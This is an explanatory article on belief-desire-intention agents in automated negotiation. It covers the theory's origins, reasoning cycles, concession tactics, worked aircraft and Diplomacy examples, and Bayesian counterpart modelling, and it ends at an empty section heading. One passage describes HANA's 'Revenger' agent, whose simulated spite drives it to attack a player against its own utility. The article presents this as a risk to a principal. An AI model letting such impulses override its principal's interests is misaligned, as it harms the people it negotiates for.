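# Can BDI agents be trusted to negotiate on their own?

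## What is a BDI agent?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that stores beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly and chooses its actions by reasoning over them. The design grew out of a philosopher's account of how people plan, and engineers have since applied it to tasks such as air-traffic management and fault diagnosis on the space shuttle. It also suits negotiation, because a negotiator needs beliefs about the other side, wants several things at once, and must commit to a plan before knowing all the facts. Whether a BDI agent should negotiate unsupervised depends a good deal on the quality of its beliefs and on how much damage a false one can do.

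A BDI agent might buy steel for a small machine shop. The shop is its principal, the party it negotiates for, and the steel merchant is its counterpart. The agent's beliefs are its information about the world, which may be false, such as that the shop has three weeks of stock left, that the merchant last quoted €940 a tonne, and that the merchant wants to empty a warehouse before the quarter ends. Its desires are the outcomes it should bring about, such as a low price and delivery within two weeks. These may conflict, since the fastest merchant may also be the most expensive. An intention is a desire the agent has committed to. Once it commits to buying forty tonnes from this merchant by Friday, it stops comparing merchants and starts working out what to offer. Researchers call the step of making that commitment deliberation.

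### From a theory of planning to working programs

Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejected the view, held by many philosophers of action, that an intention is just the right combination of beliefs and desires. A person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but intending both with that knowledge would be irrational. Intentions have to fit together because they are parts of plans, and people cannot coordinate their actions with a plan that cannot succeed if their beliefs are true. Bratman (1987) later developed a full planning theory, in which intentions belong to partial plans that people fill in as they go.

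In Bratman's theory, a planner's intentions should be consistent, include the means the planner thinks necessary, and resist reconsideration. His original defence of these demands was practical: over the long run, people who meet them get more of what they want. Critics object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) recounts, that a habit that works on average can still recommend the wrong act in a particular case, so the theory seems to endorse a useful kind of irrationality. Some philosophers call the alleged demands a myth. Others worry that a planner who resists reconsideration will miss changes in what morality requires. Engineers adopted the habit without having to settle the argument, but their agents can also keep to a plan when it is the wrong one.

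Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for a machine. Computation takes time, and the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that the world will change and undermine the assumptions it is reasoning from. Existing plans help by limiting what the agent has to think about. A compatibility filter discards options that clash with current plans, and it must use little computation itself, or it saves none. A filter override lets a clashing option through when it meets conditions set by the designer. If a rival merchant offers the steel buyer one per cent off, the filter discards the offer. An offer of twenty per cent off might trigger the override, and the agent would then weigh it against its present plan, which it might still keep. The designer has to make the override sensitive enough to catch real opportunities,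 but not so sensitive that the agent reopens its plans at every surprise and loses the benefit of having them.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, then developed a logic for these agents, starting from an ordinary decision tree, which has branches for the agent's choices and for chance events, probabilities on the chance branches, and payoffs at the ends. They split the tree at every chance event, so that each outcome yields a separate tree containing only choices. Each of these trees is a "possible world", one way the environment might be. For the steel buyer, the merchant's warehouse is full in one world and half empty in another, and both worlds branch according to what the buyer offers. Beliefs correspond to the worlds the agent considers possible, desires to the worlds it wants to bring about, and intentions to the best courses of action within those. To cover cases where nobody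 has good numbers, Rao and Georgeff also reduced the probabilities and payoffs to yes or no, so that the agent either believes a proposition or does not. This is a loss for a negotiator, who seldom knows anything about the other side for certain. Later work restored degrees of belief in several ways. One of these, included in de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan's survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, is a version of the agent language AgentSpeak that uses Bayesian networks.

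The logic can also express how firmly an agent should hold to its commitments. A blindly committed agent refuses any new belief or desire that would conflict with them. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops intentions accordingly. An open-minded agent also drops intentions when its desires change. Rao and Georgeff left the choice to the user.

Nobody could run the logic directly, because proving theorems in it might take unlimited time. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), one of the first working BDI systems, therefore used a simpler design. It kept only simple facts about the present as beliefs, used a library of plans that programmers had written in advance, and represented each intention as a stack of plans under way. Rao (1996) observed that working systems generally treated the three attitudes as data structures, while theorists treated them as logical operators. To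 narrow this gap, Rao proposed AgentSpeak(L), a small language with exact rules of execution. Jason, a programming platform that many researchers use, extends AgentSpeak(L).

OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in the mid-1990s, shows most clearly what these programs could do. It ran one agent for each arriving aircraft, plus others for wind, trajectories and landing order, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at a time. The sequencing agent kept to a landing order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it reconsider. Rao and Georgeff, who helped to develop the approach, reported no measure of how good the system's decisions were. The one figure they gave was for upkeep. In a related air-combat simulation, changing the pilots' tactics had taken two months and came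 to take less than a day. The agents in OASIS also served a common purpose and had no reason to mislead one another, unlike a steel merchant, who may have several.

### The reasoning cycle

All these systems run a loop. Suppose the merchant writes: €930 a tonne, delivery in three weeks.

1. **Perceive.** The message enters the program as an event.
2. **Revise beliefs.** The program stores the new quote, removes the old one and checks for contradictions. Jason can attach a source and a time to each belief, which lets a buyer keep what the merchant asserted apart from what the shop's own stock records show.
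3. **Generate options.** The program searches its library for plans that fit the event and its current beliefs. Here it might find plans for accepting, making a counter-offer, asking for faster delivery and walking away.
4. **Deliberate.** It commits to one or more of these options, which become intentions.
5. **Act.** It carries out the next step of an intention, say by sending a counter-offer of €900, then drops any intention that it has fulfilled or now believes impossible, and begins again.

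A plan in such a library has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a body of steps. In a simplified notation, one of the buyer's plans might read:

`offer(P) : P ≤ 960 ← accept(P)`

That is, the agent accepts any offer whose price P is at most 960. An agent with a rule this crude would negotiate poorly, since it would take the first tolerable price. But engineers like the approach because anyone can read the rule and see when the program will accept. The approach is also limited, because in most implementations the agent chooses from plans that a programmer foresaw and does not invent new ones.

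Without intentions, the buyer would have to compare every merchant, price and delivery date again each time a message came in. Rao and Georgeff describe a dilemma. An agent that reconsiders at every step uses too much computation and may get an answer that is already out of date, while one that never reconsiders will keep following a plan that can no longer succeed. The compromise is to keep an intention until some definite condition reopens it, although keeping one for too long also causes problems. The same worry has returned with newer systems. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) identify goal drift and endless replanning as the problems that BDI commitment prevents.

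### The parts of a negotiation

Most automated bargaining follows a protocol of alternating offers. One party proposes terms, and the other accepts, makes a counteroffer or leaves. Each party compares proposals by their utility, a number that expresses how good a deal is for it. Each also has a reservation value, the worst terms it would accept.

Suppose the machine shop can buy steel elsewhere for €960 a tonne and the merchant can sell elsewhere for €880. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal. At €910, the shop gains €50 a tonne and the merchant €30, or €2,000 and €1,200 on forty tonnes. At €980, the shop would do better to buy elsewhere. If the merchant's reservation value were €970, no price would suit both, and the right result would be an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal. An impasse is a failure only when the parties miss a deal that both would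 have accepted.

A deal is Pareto-efficient when no change to it would help one side without hurting the other. If price is the only issue, every price in the acceptable range is Pareto-efficient, because each euro the shop saves is a euro the merchant loses. With several issues, the parties can agree on a deal that isn't Pareto-efficient. *Negotiation among autonomous computational agents* (Lopes, Wooldridge and Novais, 2008) gives the example of a clothing company whose sales director has two orders, for 10,000 and 5,000 suits. The customer wants them within two months, and the logistics director insists on four. The two directors can't settle this by haggling over the number of months. But the sales director cares most about the large order, and the logistics director would like to make as few suits as sales will tolerate. They can agree on 10,000 suits in four weeks and only 4,000 in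 six, with each yielding on what matters less to them.

To find that trade, somebody has to know what the other side cares about. Lopes and colleagues point out that most formal theories assume every agent knows every other agent's payoffs. In practice, the steel buyer does not know that the merchant would go down to €880. It has to form beliefs about what the merchant wants, knows and will accept. These beliefs make up its counterpart model, which much of the literature calls an "opponent model". A demand based on too optimistic a model tends to end in impasse, and one based on too pessimistic a model gives money away.

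### Classical, language-model and hybrid agents

The agents described so far are classical BDI agents, which consist of rules or code in an agent programming language and contain no language model. A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, and its beliefs stay implicit unless someone makes it write them out. A hybrid agent combines a language model with an explicit store of beliefs or an explicit decision rule. Evidence about one kind of agent may not hold for another, even if the two seem similar.

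*From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes a typical language-model agent as a model inside a control loop that also calls tools, retrieves memories, plans and corrects errors. That sounds much like the BDI cycle. Fan and Lan examined how deep such similarities go by comparing ten older architectures, including BDI, with 42 recent systems. They graded each mechanism from 0, where old and new share only an idea or a label, to 4, where experience changes how the mechanism operates in future. A program that merely stores a record of its intention gets a 2, because the record doesn't cause the program to do anything. As of July 2026, they had found no system that combined lasting intentions, conditions for reopening them, and real control over the method in use. The grades are their own and have not been independently checked, but the distinction between recording an intention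 and being committed to it is useful for bargaining. If a language-model agent has written "never pay more than €960" in its notes, whether it is committed to that limit depends on how the note affects its response when the merchant asks for €970.

Hybrids are meant to supply the missing structure. In *astra-langchain4j*, Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea (2026) connected language models to ASTRA, an agent language in the AgentSpeak tradition. When an agent consults the model, the program adds the agent's relevant beliefs to the request, then extracts the answer in a form that the agent's plans can use. A steel buyer would send its stored quotes and stock levels with each question. Collier and colleagues tested this on noughts and crosses, where their model-driven players generally lost to a program that always took the first free square. One improved version beat that program consistently, then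 lost to it when they ran the same code on another day. They used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, small models that have long since been replaced by far stronger ones, so the defeats are weak evidence of what a hybrid could do now. With a stronger model, explicit code would still determine when to consult it and what to do with the reply.

Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, took another route and wrote a formal vocabulary for mental states, which they supplied to language models and also connected to a classical reasoning platform. It lets a user ask which beliefs gave rise to a desire, or what justifies a given belief. A principal would want to put both questions to an agent that had just overpaid. At the loose end of the range, *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), a simulation of social behaviour, uses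 the formula

Act ← BDI(*f*, *B*, *D*, *I*, *S*, *M*)

where *B*, *D* and *I* are the belief, desire and intention, *S* is the agent's social position, *M* is its memory, and *f* is a language model. BDI here organises what goes into the model, and the model works out the action. Nothing in the formula itself obliges that action to follow from the intention.

### Does a language model have beliefs?

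Researchers disagree about whether the B in such a formula refers to anything. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) put a language model's "beliefs" in quotation marks because telling the model a fact doesn't permanently update it. Older knowledge-based programs had a "tell" operation that added a statement to a database, where it stayed until somebody changed it. Language models have no such operation. If a user types that the new head of Google is Costin Bădică, the model can use the claim for the rest of the session, but what it learned in training about who runs Google stays the same, and the next user will get the old answer. Changing that requires retraining, which is slow and costly.

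Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, are more accommodating. Many language-model agents keep a written description of their situation and act on it, and Agiollo and Omicini think this text maps easily onto a belief base. They object to what they call, after earlier authors, "eliminativism", the view that notions like belief and intention become superfluous once a model performs well. They think dropping these notions weakens the engineering of the whole system. Rao and Georgeff had already accepted that a program specified in BDI terms need not contain a separate data structure for each attitude, but they recommended separate structures because these help when the program has to communicate with people and make it easier to maintain and verify.

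The two camps are partly talking about different things. Bădică and colleagues are right about the bare model, because telling it something doesn't change its stored knowledge. Agiollo and Omicini are concerned with the agent that engineers build around the model. That agent's notes can serve as beliefs, because they carry information about the world and new information changes them. Neither argument settles whether the notes determine what the agent does. Deleting "the merchant wants to empty a warehouse" from a classical agent makes every plan that requires this belief unavailable. Deleting the same sentence from a language-model agent's notes may not change its next offer at all, because the model can pick up the same idea from the rest of the conversation. Whether the notes determine the agent's actions matters more to a principal than the philosophical question, and an experiment can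 settle it.

### What counts as high stakes

A negotiation is high-stakes when a bad deal would cause large or irreversible losses, the agent's acceptance binds its principal, and there is little chance to correct a mistake afterwards. The stakes depend on more than the price. An overpriced order of forty tonnes of steel is a nuisance to a shop that can cancel within two weeks, but a ten-year contract at the same price per tonne, with heavy penalties for withdrawal, could put the shop out of business.

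BDI agents have a particular difficulty with negotiation because their reasoning cycle corrects errors by running again. OASIS could revise a landing order as long as the aircraft were in the air. After a negotiator sends a binding acceptance, the next cycle may well correct the false belief behind it, but the contract still stands. Bratman's practical case for stable plans also concerned their benefits over the long run, and a shop that signs one such contract in a decade can't average out its mistakes. The shop can limit its exposure by giving the agent a mandate that bounds what it may agree to, such as forty tonnes of steel at no more than €960. But an agent that misjudges the merchant can stay within that mandate and still pay €955 for steel that the merchant would have sold for €885.

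## How does a BDI agent decide what to offer?

Whether an agent gets a good deal within its mandate depends on how it chooses its offers. In one common design, formulas called concession tactics produce candidate offers, and a decision rule picks one of them. Two classical BDI designs from 2012 show how this works, one by haggling over an aircraft and the other by bargaining over military moves in a board game. Both leave a record that a principal could inspect, but neither comes with much evidence that it negotiates well.

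### From beliefs to an offer

*BDI Agent Architecture for Multi-Strategy Selection in Automated Negotiation* (Cao and Kiang, 2012) describes an agent that can switch tactics during a negotiation. The agent keeps four kinds of belief. Static beliefs are the tactics and the rule for choosing among them. Initial beliefs come from the user, such as the acceptable price range and how much each issue matters. Beliefs triggered by interaction are mostly the counterpart's offers. Run-time beliefs record what the agent has considered and chosen so far. The agent stores facts as triplets of object, attribute and value, such as (aircraft, max_price, $320,000).

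In each round, the agent adds the counterpart's latest offer to its beliefs and runs every tactic it has. Each tactic produces one candidate offer, which becomes a desire if its utility exceeds a threshold. The agent can't propose two prices at once, so a second rule picks the candidate with the highest utility as the intention. The agent then checks that it can still act, since the network may have failed, and sends a message of a suitable type, such as "propose", "accept", "reject" or "argue", which lets it give reasons for a proposal. Finally, it copies the round's desires and intention into its run-time beliefs. Cao and Kiang wanted this record so that the agent could explain itself to its user and draw on past cases in later negotiations.

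Intentions in this design last for a much shorter time than in Bratman's theory of planning. The agent discards its desires and intention at the end of each round, so its intention is just the message it is about to send. Any consistency from one round to the next comes from the tactics.

Another gap is that the rule for choosing among candidates ignores how likely the counterpart is to accept. It picks the candidate that would gain the agent the most if accepted, so in effect the agent always follows whichever of its tactics is toughest at that moment. Suppose the steel buyer has time for one last offer. The merchant has a 20 per cent chance of accepting €890 a tonne and an 80 per cent chance of accepting €920. Since the shop can buy elsewhere for €960, it would gain €70 a tonne from the first deal and €40 from the second. On average, the first offer earns €14 a tonne and the second €32,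 but the rule picks the first.

An earlier design by Nguyen and Jennings was more careful than Cao and Kiang's on this point, because it allowed for the chance of refusal. As Cao and Kiang describe it, a coordinator classified sellers as willing or unwilling to concede, looked up how often each strategy had succeeded with each class, and weighed that against the usual payoff. Cao and Kiang criticise the design for serving only buyers and for lacking several standard components of an agent.

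Cao and Kiang meant their agent to take risks. They cite research in which people with challenging goals took more risks when negotiating, and they argue that a failed negotiation does little harm because the user can start another. They also assume that a person will decide whether to accept the agent's result. Both assumptions are reasonable for routine purchases but unsafe when the stakes are high.

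### How fast to concede

Cao and Kiang took their tactics from a 1998 paper by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings. A time-dependent tactic bases each offer on how much time has passed, and typically concedes faster as the deadline approaches. Suppose the steel merchant opens at €960, will go no lower than €880, and has ten rounds to come down. It could drop by €8 each round. It could also stay close to €960 until the last two or three rounds, or concede most of the €80 early to secure a quick deal.

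An imitative tactic responds to what the counterpart does. If the shop raises its offer by €5, the merchant lowers its price by €5, and if the shop repeats its offer, the merchant keeps its price the same. This protects an agent from a counterpart that takes concessions without making any. Imitative tactics differ in which aspect of the counterpart's behaviour they copy and how closely. A third family, resource-dependent tactics, works like the time-dependent kind but uses some other quantity instead of time, such as the bandwidth a supplier has left to sell.

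*Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Multi-agent System for Cloud Marketplace Negotiation* (Deochake, 2022) combines time and resources in a design for buying computing capacity. Each of a company's services has its own BDI agent, which starts negotiating when the service runs short. If two agents from one company approach the same seller, a monitor tells them to share their offers so that they don't bid each other up. To decide how cooperative to be, an agent multiplies the latest change in cost, the urgency of its need and the share of time remaining. It concedes if the product exceeds a threshold and otherwise holds firm. Taken literally, this rule makes the agent less likely to concede as time runs out, the reverse of the usual time-dependent tactic. A simulation could show whether that leads to needless impasses, but the paper's outline has no section on evaluation.

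### An aircraft sale

Cao and Kiang demonstrated their own agent on a single sale. Rosa Inc. is selling an aircraft to Casa Ltd., and the companies' agents have to settle a price between $300,000 and $320,000 and a warranty of up to 24 months. The seller gives price a weight of 0.7 and warranty a weight of 0.3. Each issue gets a score from 0 to 1, and the utility of a deal is the weighted sum. With *P* as the price in dollars and *W* as the warranty in months, the seller's utility is

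*u* = 0.7 × (*P* − 300,000) / 20,000 + 0.3 × (24 − *W*) / 24

The seller's ideal deal, $320,000 with no warranty, scores 1, and its worst, $300,000 with a 24-month warranty, scores 0. An offer of $317,000 with a 12-month warranty scores 0.85 on price and 0.5 on warranty, so its utility is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.745.

The sale took five rounds. The figures in brackets are utilities for the seller.

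| Round | Buyer's proposal | Time-dependent candidate | Imitative candidate | Seller's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000, 24 months (0) | $320,000, 6 months (0.925) | $320,000, 6 months (0.925) | $320,000, 6 months |
| 2 | $305,000, 18 months (0.25) | $317,000, 12 months (0.745) | $315,000, 12 months (0.675) | $317,000, 12 months |
| 3 | $307,000, 18 months (0.32) | $313,000, 12 months (0.605) | $315,000, 12 months (0.675) | $315,000, 12 months |
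| 4 | $310,000, 18 months (0.425) | $310,000, 18 months (0.425) | $312,000, 12 months (0.57) | $312,000, 12 months |
| 5 | $310,000, 12 months (0.5) | $305,000, 12 months (0.325) | $312,000, 18 months (0.495) | Accept |

Cao and Kiang report 0.595 for the time-dependent candidate in round 3, but their formula gives 0.605. The seller makes the same choice with either value.

In round 2, the time-dependent tactic produced a more demanding offer than the imitative one, so the seller used it. From round 3, the time-dependent tactic conceded faster, so the seller switched to the imitative tactic, which matches the buyer's concessions exactly. When the buyer raised its price by $2,000 in round 3, the imitative tactic cut the seller's last price by $2,000. When the buyer accepted six months less warranty in round 5, the tactic added six months to the seller's warranty offer.

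By then the buyer's proposal was worth 0.5 to the seller, while the seller's own next candidates were worth 0.325 and 0.495. Either one would have asked for less than the buyer had already offered, so the seller accepted $310,000 with 12 months. The decision was close, since the gap between 0.5 and 0.495 is worth about $140 on the price. The comparison doesn't show whether 0.5 was good enough for Rosa, because the example gives no figure for what the company could get from another buyer.

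The demonstration shows that the design is complete enough to take a sale from first offer to acceptance, and that a reader can trace every choice to a number. It doesn't show that switching tactics helped. If the seller had used only the imitative tactic against the same sequence of buyer's offers, it would have proposed $310,000 with 12 months in round 4, the terms the buyer was about to offer. Cao and Kiang left comparing one tactic with several for future work. They also suggest that switching hides the agent's strategy from its counterpart, but they don't report that the buyer in their example tried to work it out. A single sale also can't show how often the agent would reach an impasse, or how it would do against a tougher buyer.

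### The deal the seller missed

The buyer gives price and warranty equal weights of 0.5. Cao and Kiang calculated utilities only for the seller, so the buyer's figures below are a new calculation, which applies their scoring functions to the buyer's weights:

*u* = 0.5 × (320,000 − *P*) / 20,000 + 0.5 × *W* / 24

| Deal | Seller's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| $310,000, 12 months (agreed) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
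| $315,000, 24 months | 0.525 | 0.625 |
| $320,000, 24 months | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both sides would have preferred $315,000 with a two-year warranty, so the agreed deal was not Pareto-efficient. Another year of warranty lowers the seller's utility by 0.15 and raises the buyer's by 0.25, while another $5,000 raises the seller's by 0.175 and lowers the buyer's by only 0.125. At $320,000 with a two-year warranty, the seller's utility would have been 0.7 and the buyer would have been no worse off than under the actual deal.

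The buyer's concession in the last round made the deal worse overall. The buyer gave up six months of warranty, which lowered the deal's value to the buyer by 0.125 and raised its value to the seller by only 0.075. The imitative tactic then produced an offer to return six months without a higher price in exchange, because it copies the size of a concession without accounting for its value to each side.

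The seller lacked a counterpart model. The architecture has room for beliefs about the other party, but in this sale the seller stored only the buyer's five offers and had no way to learn from them that the buyer cared more about the warranty than the seller did. More computing power would not have helped, because the seller could already have scored every possible deal in an instant. There are only 105, counting prices in whole thousands and warranties in six-month steps.

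Rosa would not have learned of the loss by checking the agent's log. The log contains only the candidates that the two tactics produced, which did not include the better deal, and the seller chose the best of them in all five decisions.

A language-model agent can miss such a deal for the same reason. The BDI architecture applies less directly to these agents, because they may make an offer without scoring any alternatives. An engineer can add a scoring step, which makes the agent a hybrid.

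### Bargaining over joint plans

Price and warranty are simple issues because an offer close to a good one is usually good too. Many negotiations are about who will do what, and there a small change can ruin a plan. *HANA* (Fabregues and Sierra, 2012) proposes a classical BDI design for these cases, the Human-Aware Negotiation Architecture. Its test case is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War. The players negotiate in private, then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can support another player's attack, so the players need each other's help, but the rules don't force them to keep their promises.

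In one of Fabregues and Sierra's examples, Italy wants an Austrian fleet to support its army's move from Tyrol to Venice. Italy could just ask for the support, or it could also promise to make the move, which looks more balanced, but neither proposal gives Austria anything. Austria has a reason to agree only if Italy also offers to support an Austrian army moving into Tyrol. To find that proposal, Italy has to search through combinations of both powers' moves.

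HANA decides what to offer using graded beliefs, which are probabilities. For each unit on the board, the agent assigns a probability to every order the unit might receive, and these add up to 1. It also keeps probabilities for what the other players may say next. To find the probability of a plan, it multiplies the probabilities of the actions in it. If Italy thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the Austrian fleet will give its support and a 0.7 chance that the Austrian army will move as planned, its confidence that Austria will do both is 0.63. Multiplying treats the two actions as independent, which is doubtful when one player commands both units, because if Austria means to betray Italy, it will probably do neither.

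Desires and intentions also have degrees. The agent has three basic intentions: to propose something, to reply to a proposal and to carry out its moves. It acts on the strongest, which is proposing at the start of a round, replying when a proposal arrives, and carrying out its moves at the deadline.

The agent can't examine every plan, and while it searches, other players are making agreements that rule out some of its plans. Fabregues and Sierra therefore had it search and negotiate at the same time. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of plans, combines and alters them, and gives those with higher expected utility a better chance of contributing to the next generation. The agent therefore has a ranking of reasonably good plans at any moment. It drops joint plans if it has too little confidence that the other players will do their part, and it can require more confidence as the deadline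 approaches.

The negotiating part of the program splits the ranked plans into proposals that each involve only two players. If Austria accepts one, both sides are committed to the actions in it. The agent then raises the probabilities it assigns to those actions, discards plans that conflict with them, and searches among the rest. A rejection also helps it judge which plans are worth pursuing. Because the agent can hold several two-party negotiations at once, an agreement with Austria may change what it then proposes to Russia.

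To decide whether a proposal is good enough, the agent compares it with an aspiration level *A*, which falls as time passes:

*A* = *g* + ((*t*max − *t*) / *t*max)^*τ* × (1 − *g*)

Here *t* is the time elapsed, *t*max is the deadline, *g* is the minimum value the agent can guarantee itself, and *τ*, a number from 0 to 1, controls how quickly it concedes. If *g* is 0.4 and *τ* is 1, the agent demands 0.7 at the halfway point and 0.46 when a tenth of the time is left. If *τ* is 0.5, it holds out longer, demanding about 0.82 and 0.59 at those times. A conservative agent sets *g* to the best result it expects from its own moves alone, which serves as its reservation value. Other strategies put more weight on finding out what the other players will do.

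HANA handles uncertainty much better than the aircraft seller does, but part of the same gap remains. The simplest way of ranking proposals that Fabregues and Sierra describe scores the situation that would follow if the counterpart accepted, without discounting for the chance that it won't. Their confidence measure concerns whether other players will do their part in a plan. In an earlier version, described in *An agent architecture for simultaneous bilateral negotiations*, they multiplied a plan's utility by that confidence, so an excellent plan with an unreliable partner could rank below a modest one with a dependable partner.

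The agent is also exposed to broken promises. In the case Fabregues and Sierra describe, it trusts the other players fully and raises the probability of every promised action to 1. They note that a less trusting agent should use a lower probability, but they left the trust model needed to set it for later work. The protocol also has no penalty for defection. *Abridgement of HANA* explains that the other agents have to punish it themselves, for example by no longer relying on the offender. That can work in a game with many rounds, but a company that signs one large contract may never get the chance to retaliate.

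HANA can also represent emotions, because its designers wanted it to negotiate with people. They describe an agent called Revenger, which has an aggressive personality and comes to see another player, Beth, as an enemy. It forms a strong intention to attack her even though other plans would be easier and bring it more utility. A player might enjoy such an opponent, but a principal would not want a purchasing agent to turn down a good price out of spite. An engineer who used this part of the design for business would have to make sure that simulated emotions could not override the principal's interests.

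### Eight hundred games of Diplomacy

Fabregues and Sierra (2012) report no experiments with HANA. The closest evidence is an experiment with simpler agents in Fabregues Vinent's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Facing the Challenge of Automated Negotiation with Humans*. The experiment was meant to show that DipGame, a software platform built around Diplomacy, was suitable for testing negotiators.

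Fabregues Vinent ran eight sets of 100 Diplomacy games. The first set had no negotiating agents among its seven players, the second had one, and so on up to seven. All the agents chose their moves with the same program, adapted from an existing player called DumbBot, so the ability to negotiate was the only intended difference between them. The negotiators had five minutes to talk in each movement phase. They looked for help that would improve their own plans and accepted a proposal if it led to a plan at least as good as the one they already had. They did not estimate what a deal was worth to the other side or model the other players' behaviour.

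If negotiating made no difference, three negotiators among seven players would together win about 43 per cent of games. The negotiators won more than their expected share. The thesis presents the percentages only in a chart, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state. Sets in which none or all of the players negotiated can't be used for this comparison, which leaves 600 games, minus a few that Fabregues Vinent excluded because they ran past thirty minutes.

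Because the agents shared a playing program, this is good evidence that even crude bargaining helps in Diplomacy against opponents that can't bargain. It is not evidence for HANA, because the agents lacked its graded beliefs and its combined search and negotiation. The thesis says only that testing HANA "is now possible". HANA was also designed to negotiate with people, but no people took part in the 800 games. And a player may win after several bad bargains if its rivals made worse ones, so a high win rate doesn't show that an agent bargained well.

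More recent Diplomacy negotiators use language models. According to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), most evaluations of AI negotiators measure win rates, the efficiency of deals or the balance of concessions, and fewer examine the tactics that lead to these results.

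## How does it form and use beliefs about its counterpart?

The aircraft seller in Cao and Kiang's example missed a better deal because it stored the buyer's offers without working out what they revealed. An agent can do better by treating each offer and remark as evidence about the other side, and probability theory gives an exact rule for doing so. A well-designed classical BDI agent uses the resulting beliefs to calculate its next offer. Language-model agents can also describe their counterparts accurately, but in recent experiments those descriptions had little effect on how well they bargained.

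### What a counterpart model holds

Yu, Ren and Zhang note that negotiators are unwilling to reveal their deadlines, reservation values or strategies, because the other side could use these to force a worse outcome on them. If the steel merchant admitted that it would go down to €880 a tonne, the machine shop would offer €880. But this secrecy also hides trades that would help both sides.

An agent therefore has to infer what it isn't told. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveyed nearly two decades of methods for doing this and found that these methods learn only four types of attribute: the counterpart's preferences, deadline, rule for accepting offers and style of making them.

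An agent that knows its counterpart's priorities can look for trades between price and delivery. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig et al., 2020) explains that if an agent knows what its counterpart will accept, it can pick the acceptable offer it likes best. It can also use the deadline to judge whether stalling could work, and the counterpart's negotiating style to judge when to demand more. Style is hard to learn because the counterpart may change it halfway through the negotiation.

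An agent learns about its counterpart mainly from the series of offers. Baarslag and colleagues point out that two programs may exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, while two people may exchange only about ten. With so few offers, an agent's conclusions depend heavily on its initial assumptions. This is a problem for high-stakes deals, which often involve people.

People make up for the shortage by talking, and an agent can learn that way too. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly assumes that the merchant has no lorry free this month, and so never proposes early delivery. It may never discover the mistake if the protocol allows only offers. When the protocol also allows arguments, the merchant can mention the lorry, and the agent must decide whether to believe the claim. According to Vente and colleagues, several researchers have noted that revising beliefs in this way can prevent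 an impasse caused by a wrong assumption.

A counterpart's offers can also suggest different priorities from its words. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a test built from recorded conversations in which pairs of people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Following the BDI scheme, annotators marked each speaker's desires and beliefs, and the intentions came from strategy labels already in the collection. In one conversation, a camper stresses a need for food, and the annotators record that the partner believes the camper wants food most, then firewood, then water. In the next round, the camper gives up a package of food but still asks for all the firewood, so the annotators move firewood to first place. The language models of 2024 were consistently worse than people at following such changes, but much stronger models have since replaced them.

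### Updating a belief

Suppose the shop's agent considers two types of merchant. A tough merchant lowers its price only a little in each round, and a conceding one lowers it quickly. The agent has no reason to think either type more likely, so it gives each a starting probability, or prior, of 0.5. It also estimates that a tough merchant makes a small concession, under €5 a tonne, with probability 0.7, and that a conceding merchant does so with probability 0.2.

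The merchant now lowers its price from €940 to €937. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of this evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(tough | one small concession) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 0.78

This new probability is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next round. If the merchant then drops to €935, another small concession, the agent calculates again:

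P(tough | two small concessions) = (0.78 × 0.7) / (0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

Each small concession multiplies the odds that the merchant is tough by 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5, so two of them move the odds from even to 3.5 to 1 and then to about 12 to 1. A large concession lowers the odds. If any move that isn't a small concession counts as a large one, a tough merchant makes a large concession with probability 0.3 and a conceding merchant with probability 0.8. One large concession after two small ones would bring the probability that the merchant is tough back down to 0.82.

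The belief matters only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose the shop has time for one last offer and can buy elsewhere for €960. A tough merchant would accept €890 with probability 0.1 and €920 with probability 0.6. A conceding merchant would accept €890 with probability 0.9 and would certainly accept €920. The agent can multiply the gain from each offer by the chance that the merchant accepts it.

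| Evidence so far | Probability of "tough" | Average gain from offering €890 | Average gain from offering €920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | €35 a tonne | €32 a tonne |
| One small concession | 0.78 | €19 | €28 |
| Two small concessions | 0.92 | €11 | €25 |

The agent should offer €890 when it has no evidence and €920 after a single small concession. This rule accounts for the chance of refusal, which Cao and Kiang's agent ignored.

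The conclusion is only as reliable as the figures 0.7 and 0.2, which must come from past negotiations or a designer's guess. If the true figures were 0.5 and 0.4, two small concessions would raise the probability of toughness only to 0.61. The calculation also assumes that the two concessions are independent once the merchant's type is known. If the merchant's manager was away that morning and the sales clerk had no authority to offer more, both small concessions have the same cause and should count for less.

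The list of hypotheses can also be too short. A merchant whose costs prevent it from going below €930 will make small concessions too, whatever its style. An agent that considers only "tough" and "conceding" can't tell whether a merchant is unwilling to go lower, unable to, or faking toughness. Adding hypotheses helps, but the number of combinations grows fast. Three styles, five possible reservation values and four possible deadlines make sixty, and the agent needs to know how likely every offer would be under each one.

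### What the counterpart believes

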